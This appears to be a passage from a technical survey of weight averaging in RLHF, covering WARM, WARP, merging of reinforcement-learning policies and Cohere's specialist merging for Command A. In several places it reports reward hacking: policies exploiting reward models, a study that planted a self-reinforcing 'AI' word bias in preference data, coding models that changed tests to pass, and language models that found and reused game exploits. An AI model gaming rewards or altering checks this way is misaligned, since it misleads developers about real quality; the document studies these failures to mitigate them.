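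The same PaLM model labelled the training pairs and judged these comparisons, so the 79.4% win rate measures how well the policy matches that model's preferences. If the model overrates long summaries, a policy that learns to write them will have a higher win rate. The control reward model has the same weakness if it was trained on the same model's labels. The 3,500-step policy was also the best of all the policies the team compared, so its win rate is probably partly due to luck.

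The comparison with ensembles is also limited, because the team tested ensembles of only two reward models to save computing. Averaging the same two models is a fair comparison, and it gave clearly better control scores in reinforcement learning. But the experiments don't show whether six averaged models would beat an ensemble of six.

### The p² argument

When reward models have similar weights, an average and an ensemble should behave almost identically. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer reward model to explain why they differed after the label flipping. The first layer detects a feature of an answer, such as its length, with strength $a$, and the second layer gives that feature weight $b$. The feature adds $ab$ to the score, so it has an effect only if neither $a$ nor $b$ is zero. A run that has learned the feature has $a = b = 1$, and one that hasn't has $a = b = 0$.

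Suppose each run learns the feature with probability $p$. In a large ensemble, a fraction $p$ of the models add 1 to the score and the rest add 0, so the mean contribution is

$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p .$$

Averaging the weights instead gives $a = p$ and $b = p$, and the contribution is

$$p \cdot p = p^2 .$$

Ensembling and weight averaging both reduce the influence of rare features, but averaging reduces it much more. A feature that 90% of runs learn counts for 0.9 in the ensemble and 0.81 in the average, while one that 20% learn counts for 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the average.

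These figures assume a very large number of runs. With $K$ runs, the feature's expected contribution in the averaged model is $p^2 + p(1-p)/K$, because the share of runs that learn it varies around $p$.

| Method | Feature with $p$ = 0.9 | Feature with $p$ = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of any size | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Average of 2 models | 0.855 | 0.12 | 7 |
| Average of 6 models | 0.825 | 0.067 | 12 |
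| Average of very many models | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20 |

This fits the experiment with flipped labels. Runs trained on the data in different orders probably memorize different peculiarities, so each peculiarity has a low $p$ and averaging nearly removes it.

The derivation mainly assumes that features don't overlap, that an answer is a list of its features plus a little noise, and that a run detects a feature completely or not at all. It also assumes unlimited training data. The all-or-nothing assumption is the hardest to accept for fine-tuned models, because pre-training has probably given every copy a detector for something as simple as length. In that case $a$ is 1 in every run and only $b$ varies, so the average gives the feature a weight of $p$, as in the ensemble. But if a feature needs $L$ layers that each run must learn from scratch, the weight falls to $p^L$. The argument is therefore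 a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The weight that averaging gives a feature also doesn't depend on whether the feature is a good guide to quality. Because that weight is the square of the share of runs that learn the feature, averaging suppresses a subtle sign of a good answer if few runs learn it, and fully keeps a bias that all of them learn. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the average probably will too.

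### A bias that every run learns

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee created such a bias on purpose in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", it would about half the time give a good answer that kept mentioning "AI", and otherwise a poor answer that didn't.

They then collected preferences in the usual way. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers became a pair. In 41% of the pairs, only the better answer contained "AI". In 0.1%, only the worse answer did. Human annotators who judged a separate sample of answers produced much the same pattern. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it preferred the answer without "AI" 79% of the time when the answers had similar content. But the labels recorded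 only which answer was better, so a reward model could fit them by rewarding the word.

The researchers trained a plain reward model on these pairs, along with WARM and two other methods meant to prevent reward hacking. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer the reward model can use. RRM adds training pairs that mix in answers to other prompts. The table shows how often each reward model scored an answer with "AI" above a similar one without it, and how common the word became during reinforcement learning, starting from 19% of the policy's answers.

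| Reward model | Higher score for the answer with "AI" | Highest share of the policy's answers with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.9% | 100% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

The bias grew faster with WARM than with InfoRM or RRM, but the answers also improved more. GPT-4.1 judged the WARM policy better than the starting policy more than 90% of the time, compared with 64% for InfoRM and 70% for RRM. WARM learned to reward both answer quality and the word, which the preference pairs had consistently rewarded.

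This follows from the $p^2$ argument. All the runs train on the same pairs, and when only one answer in a pair contains the word, that answer is almost always the better one. Nearly every run should therefore learn to reward the word, which puts $p$ close to 1. Averaging the weights keeps a feature like this at nearly full strength while weakening features that fewer runs learn. Compared with a feature with $p = 0.5$, the bias counts about twice as much in an ensemble and about four times as much in a weight average.

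A simpler explanation is that averaging removed noise. On the similar answers, "AI" raised the mean score by 0.64 in WARM and 0.61 in the plain reward model, but the standard deviation of WARM's scores was only 0.97, against 1.68 for the plain model. A constant bonus decides more comparisons when scores vary less for other reasons. An ensemble would probably show the same effect, since it also removes noise. Hahm and colleagues didn't test an ensemble or report how many models went into the average, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Either way, averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the reward models share.

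Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. The researchers used four outside reward models to pick the best of up to 16 answers from the biased policy. When two answers were similar, all four models usually scored the one without "AI" higher. The word still became more common, because the policy's better answers were the ones that contained it. In another test, the bias grew even when only 5% of the preference pairs linked the word to the better answer.

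Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the word to quality, and they say it is an open question whether something similar arises in ordinary training. Milder versions seem likely. For example, thorough answers are often long, so every reward model trained on the same labels may learn to reward length.

### WARM against ensembles and other remedies

WARM prevented a collapse in tests by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO. Another language model then compared its answers with those of the SFT model it had started from, with a correction for length. The policy trained on a single plain reward model won 0.1% of the comparisons, and its answers were more than twice as long as the SFT model's. The policy trained with WARM won 60.7%.

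The best method in the study won 70.8% without averaging. It takes the difference between an answer's reward and a reference answer's reward, then passes it through an S-shaped function. The function levels off at very high rewards, so training pushes the policy less strongly towards them. This method needs only one reward model, so a developer might reasonably try it before training several. It could also be combined with WARM, which changes the reward model rather than how training uses its score. The gap between WARM and the plain reward model would probably have been smaller if the researchers had stopped the plain run before it collapsed.

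Direct comparisons with larger ensembles are scarce, but Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide an indirect one in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They trained some Llama3-8B policies with a reward model averaged from six and others with ensembles of five. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained by their own method. The table gives their method's win rate minus its loss rate, so a lower number means the other policy did better.

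| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean score | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 |

WARM did better than using the ensemble's mean score as the reward on all four tasks. Against each of the two more cautious ensembles, it did better on two tasks and worse on two. Those ensembles use disagreement between reward models, which averaging the weights discards. That information sometimes seems worth the extra computing. The comparison is rough, though, because the policies were not compared directly with each other and the average included one more reward model than the ensembles.

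In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) found that their method generally beat both a WARM average of three reward models and ensembles of four. Their method also averages weights, but those of copies trained together within a single reward model. The test used a language model with only 1.1 billion weights, and the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so the result is weak evidence about people's preferences.

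Related work suggests that averaging and ensembling often give similar results. *Merge and Guide* (2025) compares the two for value models, which predict the reward before an answer is finished. Merged value models nearly matched the ensemble, which was slightly ahead in one case. However, an ensemble can combine models with different architectures or pre-training, whereas a plain average needs matching weights. In tests of reward models for text and images, *BaseReward* (2025) reports that adding a more diverse model to an ensemble raised its mean score on text from 80.7 to 82.7.

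New preference data may help more than any way of combining old reward models, because it reduces the distribution shift itself. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy again. They compared using only the latest reward model with averaging or ensembling all the reward models trained so far. Training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far greatly improved the results. Some over-optimization remained after four rounds with every method they tried. These experiments used a policy with only 410 million weights, and a larger reward model replaced human labellers.

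### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers now often train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests, and this training uses no reward model. Averaging reward models is still useful where quality is a matter of judgement, as in summaries, advice or the tone of a conversation. Meta averaged reward models for Llama 3, and Google has trained Gemma with averaged reward models.

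Policies can also exploit automatic checks. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes coding models that changed the tests to pass them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports experiments in which five language models played a series of text games that contained an exploit. Three of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, found and used it. They often needed several games to discover it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

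Averaging can't close such a loophole. A fixed program makes the same mistake every time, so the developer has to repair the check. A reward model could still help with faults that the check misses. For instance, Fu and colleagues note that checking only the final answer can reward invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right result. A reward model that scored the reasoning could penalize this, and the developer could average several such models to reduce the errors specific to each.

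## Averaging policies in reinforcement learning

Even with a good reward model, reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the kind of text on which that reward model is reliable. Developers usually penalize this movement, but the penalty also keeps the policy from finding better answers. In *WARP* (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies), Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) propose averaging policies to get more reward for the same amount of movement. Both WARP and WARM, the method for averaging reward models, come from Google DeepMind.

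### Reward against distance from the start

The usual measure of movement is the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model. For each answer the policy writes, take the logarithm of the policy's probability for that answer divided by the reference model's probability for it. The KL divergence is the mean of these logarithms. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

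where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, not the memory of a moving average. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write some answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty takes 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, off that answer's reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the starting model gives each half the time. The best policy then depends on $\beta$.

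| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Chance of the good answer | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Too strong to allow any change | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 0.69 |

Each further gain in reward requires more KL than the last. In this example more KL does no harm, but in a real model it tends to bring reward hacking and the loss of abilities from earlier training. Ramé and colleagues also found that answers to the same prompt become more alike as KL grows. They therefore compare policies on both reward and KL. One policy is clearly better than another if it has more reward at the same KL.

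Their experiments with Gemma 7B, an open Google model, show how hard it is to choose $\beta$ when the reference is fixed. With no penalty, the policy hacked the reward model and reached a KL of 200 after about 1,000 training steps, at which point the team stopped the run. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the reward soon levelled off at about −0.62. With $\beta$ = 0.01, it levelled off at about −0.46. (The rewards are negative, but only the differences between them matter.)

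### One round of WARP

WARP replaces the fixed reference and then merges policies:

1. Start two or more reinforcement-learning runs from the same weights, each with the prompts in a different order.
2. In each run, penalize the policy for moving away from a moving average of its own weights.
3. Merge the final policies by spherical interpolation.
4. Move the merged weights most of the way back towards the weights that started the round.
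5. Use the result as the starting point for another round.

After the last round, the developer can choose any point between the SFT model and the last merged policy, depending on how much KL divergence is acceptable.

### A reference that follows the policy

The moving reference is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. With an update rate $\mu$ of 0.01, it moves 1% of the way towards the current policy at every training step. After 500 steps of a run that can last 9,000, the starting weights make up less than 1% of the average. The penalty mostly depends on how far the policy has moved in the last hundred steps or so, so it limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from its starting weights.

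The two-answer example shows how this loosens the penalty. With $\beta$ = 1, the best policy gives the good answer 73% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference and training starts again with the same $\beta$, the best policy gives the good answer 88% of the time. Halving $\beta$ with the original reference would have had the same effect. The penalty is now computed from a KL of only 0.07, although the policy's KL from the starting model is 0.33. Further updates to the reference would bring the probability of the good answer ever closer to 100%, so a moving reference alone delays reward hacking but doesn't prevent it.

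On Gemma 7B, a moving reference with $\beta$ = 0.1 gave a better trade-off than any of the fixed references, although the fixed reference with $\beta$ = 0.01 matched it at low KL. Halving $\mu$ or doubling $\beta$ improved the trade-off slightly but slowed training.

Ramé and colleagues offer a second reason for the improvement. In their runs with a fixed reference, a moving average of the policy was at least as good as the policy itself at a given KL. A penalty that pulls the policy towards such an average therefore pulls it towards a good model. The experiments don't separate this benefit from the effect of the looser penalty.

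### Merging along an arc

WARP merges two policies using their task vectors, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, which are the policies' weights minus the weights they started from. If two task vectors have the same length but point in different directions, their plain average is shorter than either of them. For example, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. A policy merged by plain averaging is therefore closer to the starting weights than either of the original policies.

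Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc between the two vectors instead of a straight line:

$$\delta_{\text{slerp}} = \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2 .$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the vectors and $\lambda$ is the position along the arc, with ½ as the midpoint. In the example, both fractions are sin 45° / sin 90° = 0.71, so the merged vector is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.

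For two vectors of equal length, the midpoint of the arc between them is their average scaled up to that length. The scaling factor depends on the angle between the vectors.

| Angle between task vectors | Length of the plain average | Stretch applied by SLERP |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40° | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 80° | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Task vectors from different supervised fine-tuning runs are typically 40° to 80° apart, according to earlier work that Ramé and colleagues cite. In their own reinforcement-learning runs, the angles were close to 90° in all 28 layers of the model. They suspect that policies diverge more because each one learns from its own answers, whereas supervised runs imitate the same examples. SLERP therefore makes more difference in reinforcement learning. It has to be applied to task vectors, because the full weights of two policies point in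 almost the same direction and SLERP on them gives nearly the same result as a plain average.

Merging two nearly perpendicular changes can help because they may still share a useful component. Suppose two task vectors of length 1 both contain the same component of length 0.2, and the rest of each is unrelated. The angle between them is about 88°. A plain average keeps the shared component at 0.2 and shrinks the unrelated part from 0.98 to 0.69. SLERP then scales both up, to 0.28 and 0.96. If the shared component is what raises the reward, the plain average gets the same benefit with a smaller change to the weights, and SLERP gets more benefit with about as large a change as each original vector.

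The measurements fit this picture. Merging two Gemma policies with SLERP gave a higher reward than either policy had, and a slightly higher KL. The plain average raised the reward less but clearly lowered the KL. The two methods are partly interchangeable, because a developer could also lengthen the plain average's vector. When the researchers did this, results were similar at low KL, but SLERP was still better at high KL. They don't explain the remaining difference, which is larger than simple geometry predicts for two equally long, perpendicular vectors.

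SLERP is defined for two models only. To merge more, Ramé and colleagues merged the first two, then merged the result with the third, and so on. With three perpendicular vectors of length 1, this gives the first two a coefficient of 0.61 each and the third 0.50, so the order matters. The team calls the procedure "certainly suboptimal", but found that results varied little between repeated experiments. Merging up to five policies kept improving the trade-off between reward and KL.

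Averaging helped only when the policies came from separate runs. The team also averaged four checkpoints from a single run, saved at steps 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000, and saw no improvement. In pre-training, averaging along one run removes noise that a high learning rate leaves behind. These policies were trained at a learning rate of only 0.000001, which may have left little noise to remove, though the researchers attribute the result to a lack of variety among the checkpoints.

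### Back towards the start, and round again

The merged policy has a high reward but also a high KL. WARP then moves it back along the straight line to the weights that started the round:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{slerp}} .$$

The usual setting is $\eta$ = 0.3, which keeps 30% of the change. Researchers had already used this kind of interpolation on supervised models, where it can recover lost abilities. Here it works because reward and KL don't fall at the same rate. Suppose a merged policy has gained 0.40 in reward at a KL of 100. If both changed in proportion to $\eta$, a setting of 0.3 would leave a gain of 0.12 at a KL of 30. On Gemma 7B, KL fell almost in proportion, but the reward gain shrank by a smaller share.

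The same step helped much less on a single, unmerged policy. With two merged policies, every point on the line back to the start had a better trade-off than the points the two training runs had passed through. Longer training also helped even when the developer wanted a low KL, because a smaller $\eta$ could move the policy back toward the start afterwards.

The best $\eta$ for starting another round depends on how much training will follow. Ramé and colleagues compared 0.3 with 0.5 and found that 0.3 was better below a KL of about 65 and 0.5 was better above it. A developer who can run only one more round might therefore prefer the larger value. Interpolating towards the start of the round gave similar results to interpolating towards the SFT model.

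### Results on Gemma 7B

The team trained two policies in each of five rounds, using conversation prompts and REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes answers more likely in proportion to their reward. Each policy trained for 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two, with 128 answers per step.

Reward alone can't show whether the policies improved, because a policy that exploits the reward model also scores well. The WARM experiments checked the results with a larger reward model. The WARP team had already used its largest reward model for training, so it compared the policies' answers directly with those of three open models from Mistral. An answer scored 1.5 if it was judged much better, 1 if better, 0.5 if slightly better and 0 for a tie, with matching negative scores for worse answers.

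| Gemma 7B policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Release 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning without merging | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
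| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The most useful comparison is with the policy trained without merging. That policy already had the moving reference, so the first round's advantage of 0.05 to 0.07 over it comes from the merging and interpolation steps. A policy would gain 0.06 if about one comparison in eight changed from a tie to a slight win. The advantage reached 0.08 to 0.11 by the third round and did not grow after that.

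This is good evidence that WARP improves the policy, but not that merging is the best use of the extra compute. The third-round policy took 2 × (9,000 + 7,000 + 7,000) = 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as one 9,000-step run, and the table has no unmerged policy trained for as many steps. The scores also have no margins of error, so the small differences among rounds 2 to 5 could be due to chance.

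Longer answers may explain part of the preference. At the same KL, policies from the third round wrote longer answers than those from the first. To counter this, the researchers trained one policy with a penalty on length and merged it with one trained without the penalty. The merged policy wrote shorter answers and had a better trade-off between reward and KL. This suggests that varying the reward adds useful differences between policies that a new prompt order does not. However, the preference scores above are for policies trained without the length penalty.

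WARP's benchmark results look more impressive. They compare the third-round policy with Gemma 7B release 1.1.

| Benchmark | Release 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |

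The 11-point gain on GSM8K doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because release 1.1 was an earlier product whose training may have differed in the reward model, the prompts and the length of the run. The unmerged policy matched release 1.1 almost exactly in the preference scores, which makes it more plausible that WARP's extra steps produced some of the benchmark gains. But Ramé and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the unmerged policy, so it could also have beaten release 1.1 on GSM8K.

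Merging also can't correct faults in the reward model that every policy learns to exploit. All the policies in a round are trained on the same reward. If they all learn to prefer long answers because those score well, merging keeps that preference. To protect against this, a developer has to change the reward, as in the length experiment, or return to a lower KL.

### Averaging in the Gemma releases

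According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google later used improved versions of both its averaging methods, WARM and WARP, in the reinforcement-learning phase of the released model Gemma 3. That phase also used an improved version of BOND, a method that trains a policy to imitate the best of several sampled answers. The sources of reward included averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and known answers to mathematics problems.

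This confirms that Google averaged reward models for Gemma 3 and used some form of WARP on its policies. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the improvements or give the number of policies or rounds, so another developer couldn't repeat the procedure from this information. It's also impossible to tell how much averaging helped. The 27-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 55.6 for Gemma 2 to 89.0 for Gemma 3, but Google had also changed the pre-training data, the rewards and the way a larger model taught the smaller one.

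It is less clear whether Gemma 4 still uses averaging. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. It doesn't mention WARM, WARP or any other weight averaging. Eight of WARP's ten authors are core contributors to Gemma 4, so the team knows the method. Google probably still averages reward models or policies in some form, but it hasn't confirmed this. The new reasoning mode makes this less certain, because a developer who trains mainly on problems with checkable answers has less use for averaged reward models and may find policies harder to merge.

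### Policies trained on checkable rewards

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparsity Curse* that such policies can merge very badly. They used public models that different developers had trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks. They merged these models in pairs and tested the results on mathematics. For comparison, they did the same with two models described as products of supervised fine-tuning.

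| Models merged | GSM8K, separate models | GSM8K, linear average | MATH, separate models | MATH, linear average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | 87.3% and 90.8% | 82.4% | 72.5% and 80.1% | 63.0% |
| MATH-RL and GPG | 87.3% and 84.2% | 83.0% | 72.5% and 77.6% | 63.3% |
| Oat-Zero and GPG | 90.8% and 84.2% | 78.4% | 80.1% and 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Two supervised models | 86.8% and 86.2% | 94.2% | 71.5% and 45.5% | 71.9% |

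Every average of two reinforcement-learning models scored below both of those models and below the base model they were trained from, which scored 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH. Averaging the supervised pair, by contrast, improved scores on both tests.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the way reinforcement learning changes the weights. In the three 7-billion-parameter policies, between 47% and 86% of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with 3% and 22% in the two supervised models. The changes in different policies were almost perpendicular in every layer, and the researchers argue that each policy had learned its own fragile shortcut. Averaging two policies halves every change that appears in only one of them, which could break both shortcuts.

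The results for WARP make it unlikely that perpendicular changes alone cause the failure. Its task vectors were also close to 90° apart, yet merging them raised the reward, even with a plain average. Other differences between the studies could matter. WARP's policies shared a reward model, a training recipe and a set of prompts, while the policies in *Sparsity Curse* came from different developers, who used different algorithms. If those policies also learned different ways of laying out a solution or marking the final answer, a merged model might mix them. The test program could then miss some correct answers, since it has to find the final answer in the model's text. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

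There are other reasons to treat the exact figures with care. The models are public ones that were not trained as matched pairs, so the comparison between supervised and reinforcement learning also reflects differences in training data. For the smaller models (1.5 billion weights), the results list the same averaged scores for two different pairs, 55.64% on GSM8K and 47.34% on MATH, which looks like an error. The general finding is better supported than any single number, because all three larger pairs lost accuracy on both tests under every established merging method the researchers tried.

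The paper's own method, SAR-Merging, reduces the damage. Where two policies changed a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the change from the policy whose answers are more sensitive to that weight. Elsewhere it adds the changes together, then drops some of the smallest at random and enlarges the others to compensate. For MATH-RL and Oat-Zero, this raised the merged scores to 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, still below the scores of either policy on its own. None of the three merges beat the better of its two policies on either test, so a developer would have done better to use one policy alone.

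### Averages chosen by AI agents

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Athanor*, where they had four AI agents post-train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 5.5 with eight GPUs. The agents had 104 hours to raise the model's mean score on six kinds of task: mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step action. They could see and reuse each other's checkpoints. The researchers gave them a merging tool but no advice on whether to use it.

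The agents averaged models repeatedly, and merging contributed to the final model. Among the final model's ancestors, the best one produced by a single agent's training alone scored 61.7. One agent then took a weighted average of models from three agents, and after this and other merging steps the score reached 65.5. Part of this rise came from multiplying the merged model's difference from the base model by 1.2 to 1.3, which improved logic but somewhat reduced knowledge. SLERP has a similar effect because it also produces a larger change from the base model than a plain average does. The last stage was fine-tuning on the merged model's own correct answers, and a further average of the resulting models scored 66.1.

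The 3.8-point rise from 61.7 to 65.5 is probably too large to be luck. When the agents retested 23 of their best candidates, the first scores turned out to be too high by 0.4 points on average and by 1.1 at most. But the rise doesn't show that merging beats more training, because the merged models combined the work of several agents, unlike the single model, and no agent tested one long run with the same total compute. The final model also did well on tasks the agents never saw, so the campaign as a whole produced real improvement. Zhou and colleagues didn't use those tasks to measure the merging steps separately.

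The agents' models had much more in common than the public models in *Sparsity Curse*. All four agents had built their first training sets mainly from the same public collection of worked reasoning, which supplied 76% to 87% of the public examples in each, so their models had probably learned to write solutions in much the same way before reinforcement learning began. WARP's policies shared even more, because they started each round from identical fine-tuned weights. A developer who plans to merge policies has good reason to fine-tune one model first and start every reinforcement-learning run from it. Merging policies that other people trained from the same base model is much riskier, and the developer should test the result against the best single policy before using it.

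## Merging specialist models into one release

A developer that plans a merge before training starts can make its models compatible. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of this approach.

### Why developers train specialists apart

Different skills need different training. Programs can check code and mathematics, so developers can generate plenty of training data and reward correct answers automatically. Training for safety and for answering questions from retrieved documents depends more on human examples and judgements. Cohere thought it would be hard to combine such different data in one dataset and training strategy. With separate specialists, each team chose its own data, settings and training method, and no team had to wait for another. The company tracked 500 measures of performance during development, which it says would have been much less practical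 with one central team.

*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 560 billion weights from Meituan, a Chinese technology company. Meituan found that reinforcement learning on several domains at once was unstable, so it trained one specialist for science and mathematics, one for code and one for agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps.

Joint training can still work. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for scientific reasoning, cites NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which learned mathematics, coding and tool use in a single reinforcement-learning run. This helps prevent forgetting because no domain is absent for long, but it requires more complex infrastructure to handle the different rewards. Cohere compared its merged model with the specialists that went into it but did not report a comparison with a jointly trained model, so its results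 don't show which approach would produce the better model.

### Command A, from base model to release

After pre-training, Cohere took six steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model to follow instructions, which gives one general model.
2. Train six specialists from that model by supervised fine-tuning: code, mathematics, safety, multilingual, retrieved documents, and general tasks with long texts.
3. Merge the six with a weighted average.
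4. Train six new specialists from the merged model, by preference tuning or reinforcement learning.
5. Merge those six.
6. Polish the result with further training on human preferences.

Starting every specialist from the general model in step 1 helps with special tokens as well as the loss barrier. Some specialists use tokens, such as the markers around a software tool call, that others never see in training. Cohere first tried taking the weights for these tokens only from the specialists that had trained them. It got much better results by teaching the general model all the tokens first and then averaging their weights like any others.

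The specialists also have to stay compatible while they train. Cohere checked for conflicts by leaving one specialist out of the merge at a time. If the other skills improved, the missing specialist had been damaging them. Even small differences in style or formatting sometimes caused this, so Cohere gave every specialist a little data from the other domains. Some of the best mathematics models also made the combined model worse, so the team first merged the mathematics candidates with instruction-following models and chose among them by how well the merged models performed.

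### Choosing the merge weights

Cohere chose each specialist's share of the weighted average by manual search. If the current merge did badly in a domain, Cohere raised the share of that domain's specialist. It also tried small changes to every share in the best merge so far. Its account of merging doesn't list the final shares.

The shares must add up to 1, so raising one specialist's share lowers the others. With six equal shares, each specialist has about 0.17. Raising code to 0.25 leaves 0.15 for each of the other five. Cohere found that a larger share usually helped a specialist's own domain, while the losses in other domains were small but hard to predict. At Command A's size, large changes to the shares moved a domain's scores by only 2% to 3%, and very few merges failed badly at anything.

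The team tried SLERP and task vectors too, and found no significant improvement over a weighted average. A weighted average is also easy to record, even when the pipeline is complicated. If the code specialist is the mean of two runs and gets a share of 0.2 in the merge, each run has a share of 0.1 in the final model.

Testing a merged model on hundreds of measures takes longer than computing the merge, which limits how many combinations a developer can try. It also makes elaborate search methods less attractive than they look in papers that optimise only one or two scores.

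### What the domains lost

Merging lowered scores by an average of 1.8% compared with the specialists. Most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's score, and some improved. Code lost the most, while general skills and work with retrieved documents lost the least. Cohere shows the average for each domain only in a chart.

That loss is surprisingly small, because an equal merge of six models keeps only a sixth of any change that only one specialist made. This may be partly because the specialists made some of the same changes, which averaging preserves. WARP's results also suggest that a model can keep much of the benefit of training after losing most of the change in its weights.

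Some differences within a domain are larger than the average difference. Cohere published HumanEval scores for both the code specialist and the final release. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems translated into several languages.

| Language | Code specialist | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| C++ | 76.8% | 81.1% |
| Rust | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Java | 76.2% | 86.0% |
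| JavaScript | 79.9% | 64.6% |
| Go | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| COBOL | 29.8% | 25.3% |

The release solved 25 fewer JavaScript problems than the specialist and 16 more Java problems. The mean of the first six languages, 77.1% against 77.5%, doesn't show either change. These scores were measured after the polishing stage, so merging may not have caused all of the differences.

A little extra training recovers much of the performance lost in merging. Cohere ran a small number of supervised training steps on a merged model, at a tenth to a twentieth of the usual learning rate, and the model then matched or beat the specialists on many measures. According to Cohere, this works because merging combines the skills but leaves them slightly out of alignment with each other.

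The full polishing stage did much more. Human judges compared an early merged model and the final release each with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Counting ties as half a win, the win rate rose from 43.2% for the early model to 50.4% for the final release on general requests, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. Some of this gain would probably have happened without a merge, since most models improve when developers train them on human preferences. Command A's final quality is therefore poor evidence for what merging achieves on its own.

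### Reinforcement learning from a merged start

Cohere found that reinforcement learning on code was more stable and gave better results when it started from a merged model. The team took a model from outside the code track, such as a merge of several specialists, and repeated the last round of supervised code training on it, including the averaging across seeds. It then started reinforcement learning. Cohere gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't explain the effect. A merged model may have a wider range of skills to build on, or its weights may lie further from the edge of the low-loss region.

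Cohere also helped keep the training stable by mixing in ordinary supervised steps and, at the end, merging the trained code specialist with its parent, the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning had begun. This merge resembles the step in WARP that moves a policy part of the way back to its start. Cohere also used merging to restore skills that a specialist had lost. For example, most specialists trained on short texts and often got worse at handling long ones, and merging a specialist with the earlier model recovered much of that ability.

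The second merge in the pipeline is also a counterexample to *Sparsity Curse*, in which averages of reinforcement-learning policies scored below their base model. Cohere's six specialists at that stage had all learned from preference pairs or checkable rewards, but they still merged well. Unlike the public models in *Sparsity Curse*, they shared a fine-tuned starting point and some training data. They also trained mainly on stored answers rather than new ones each policy generated, which probably kept them closer together.

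### Occamy-1.0, a soup of two specialists

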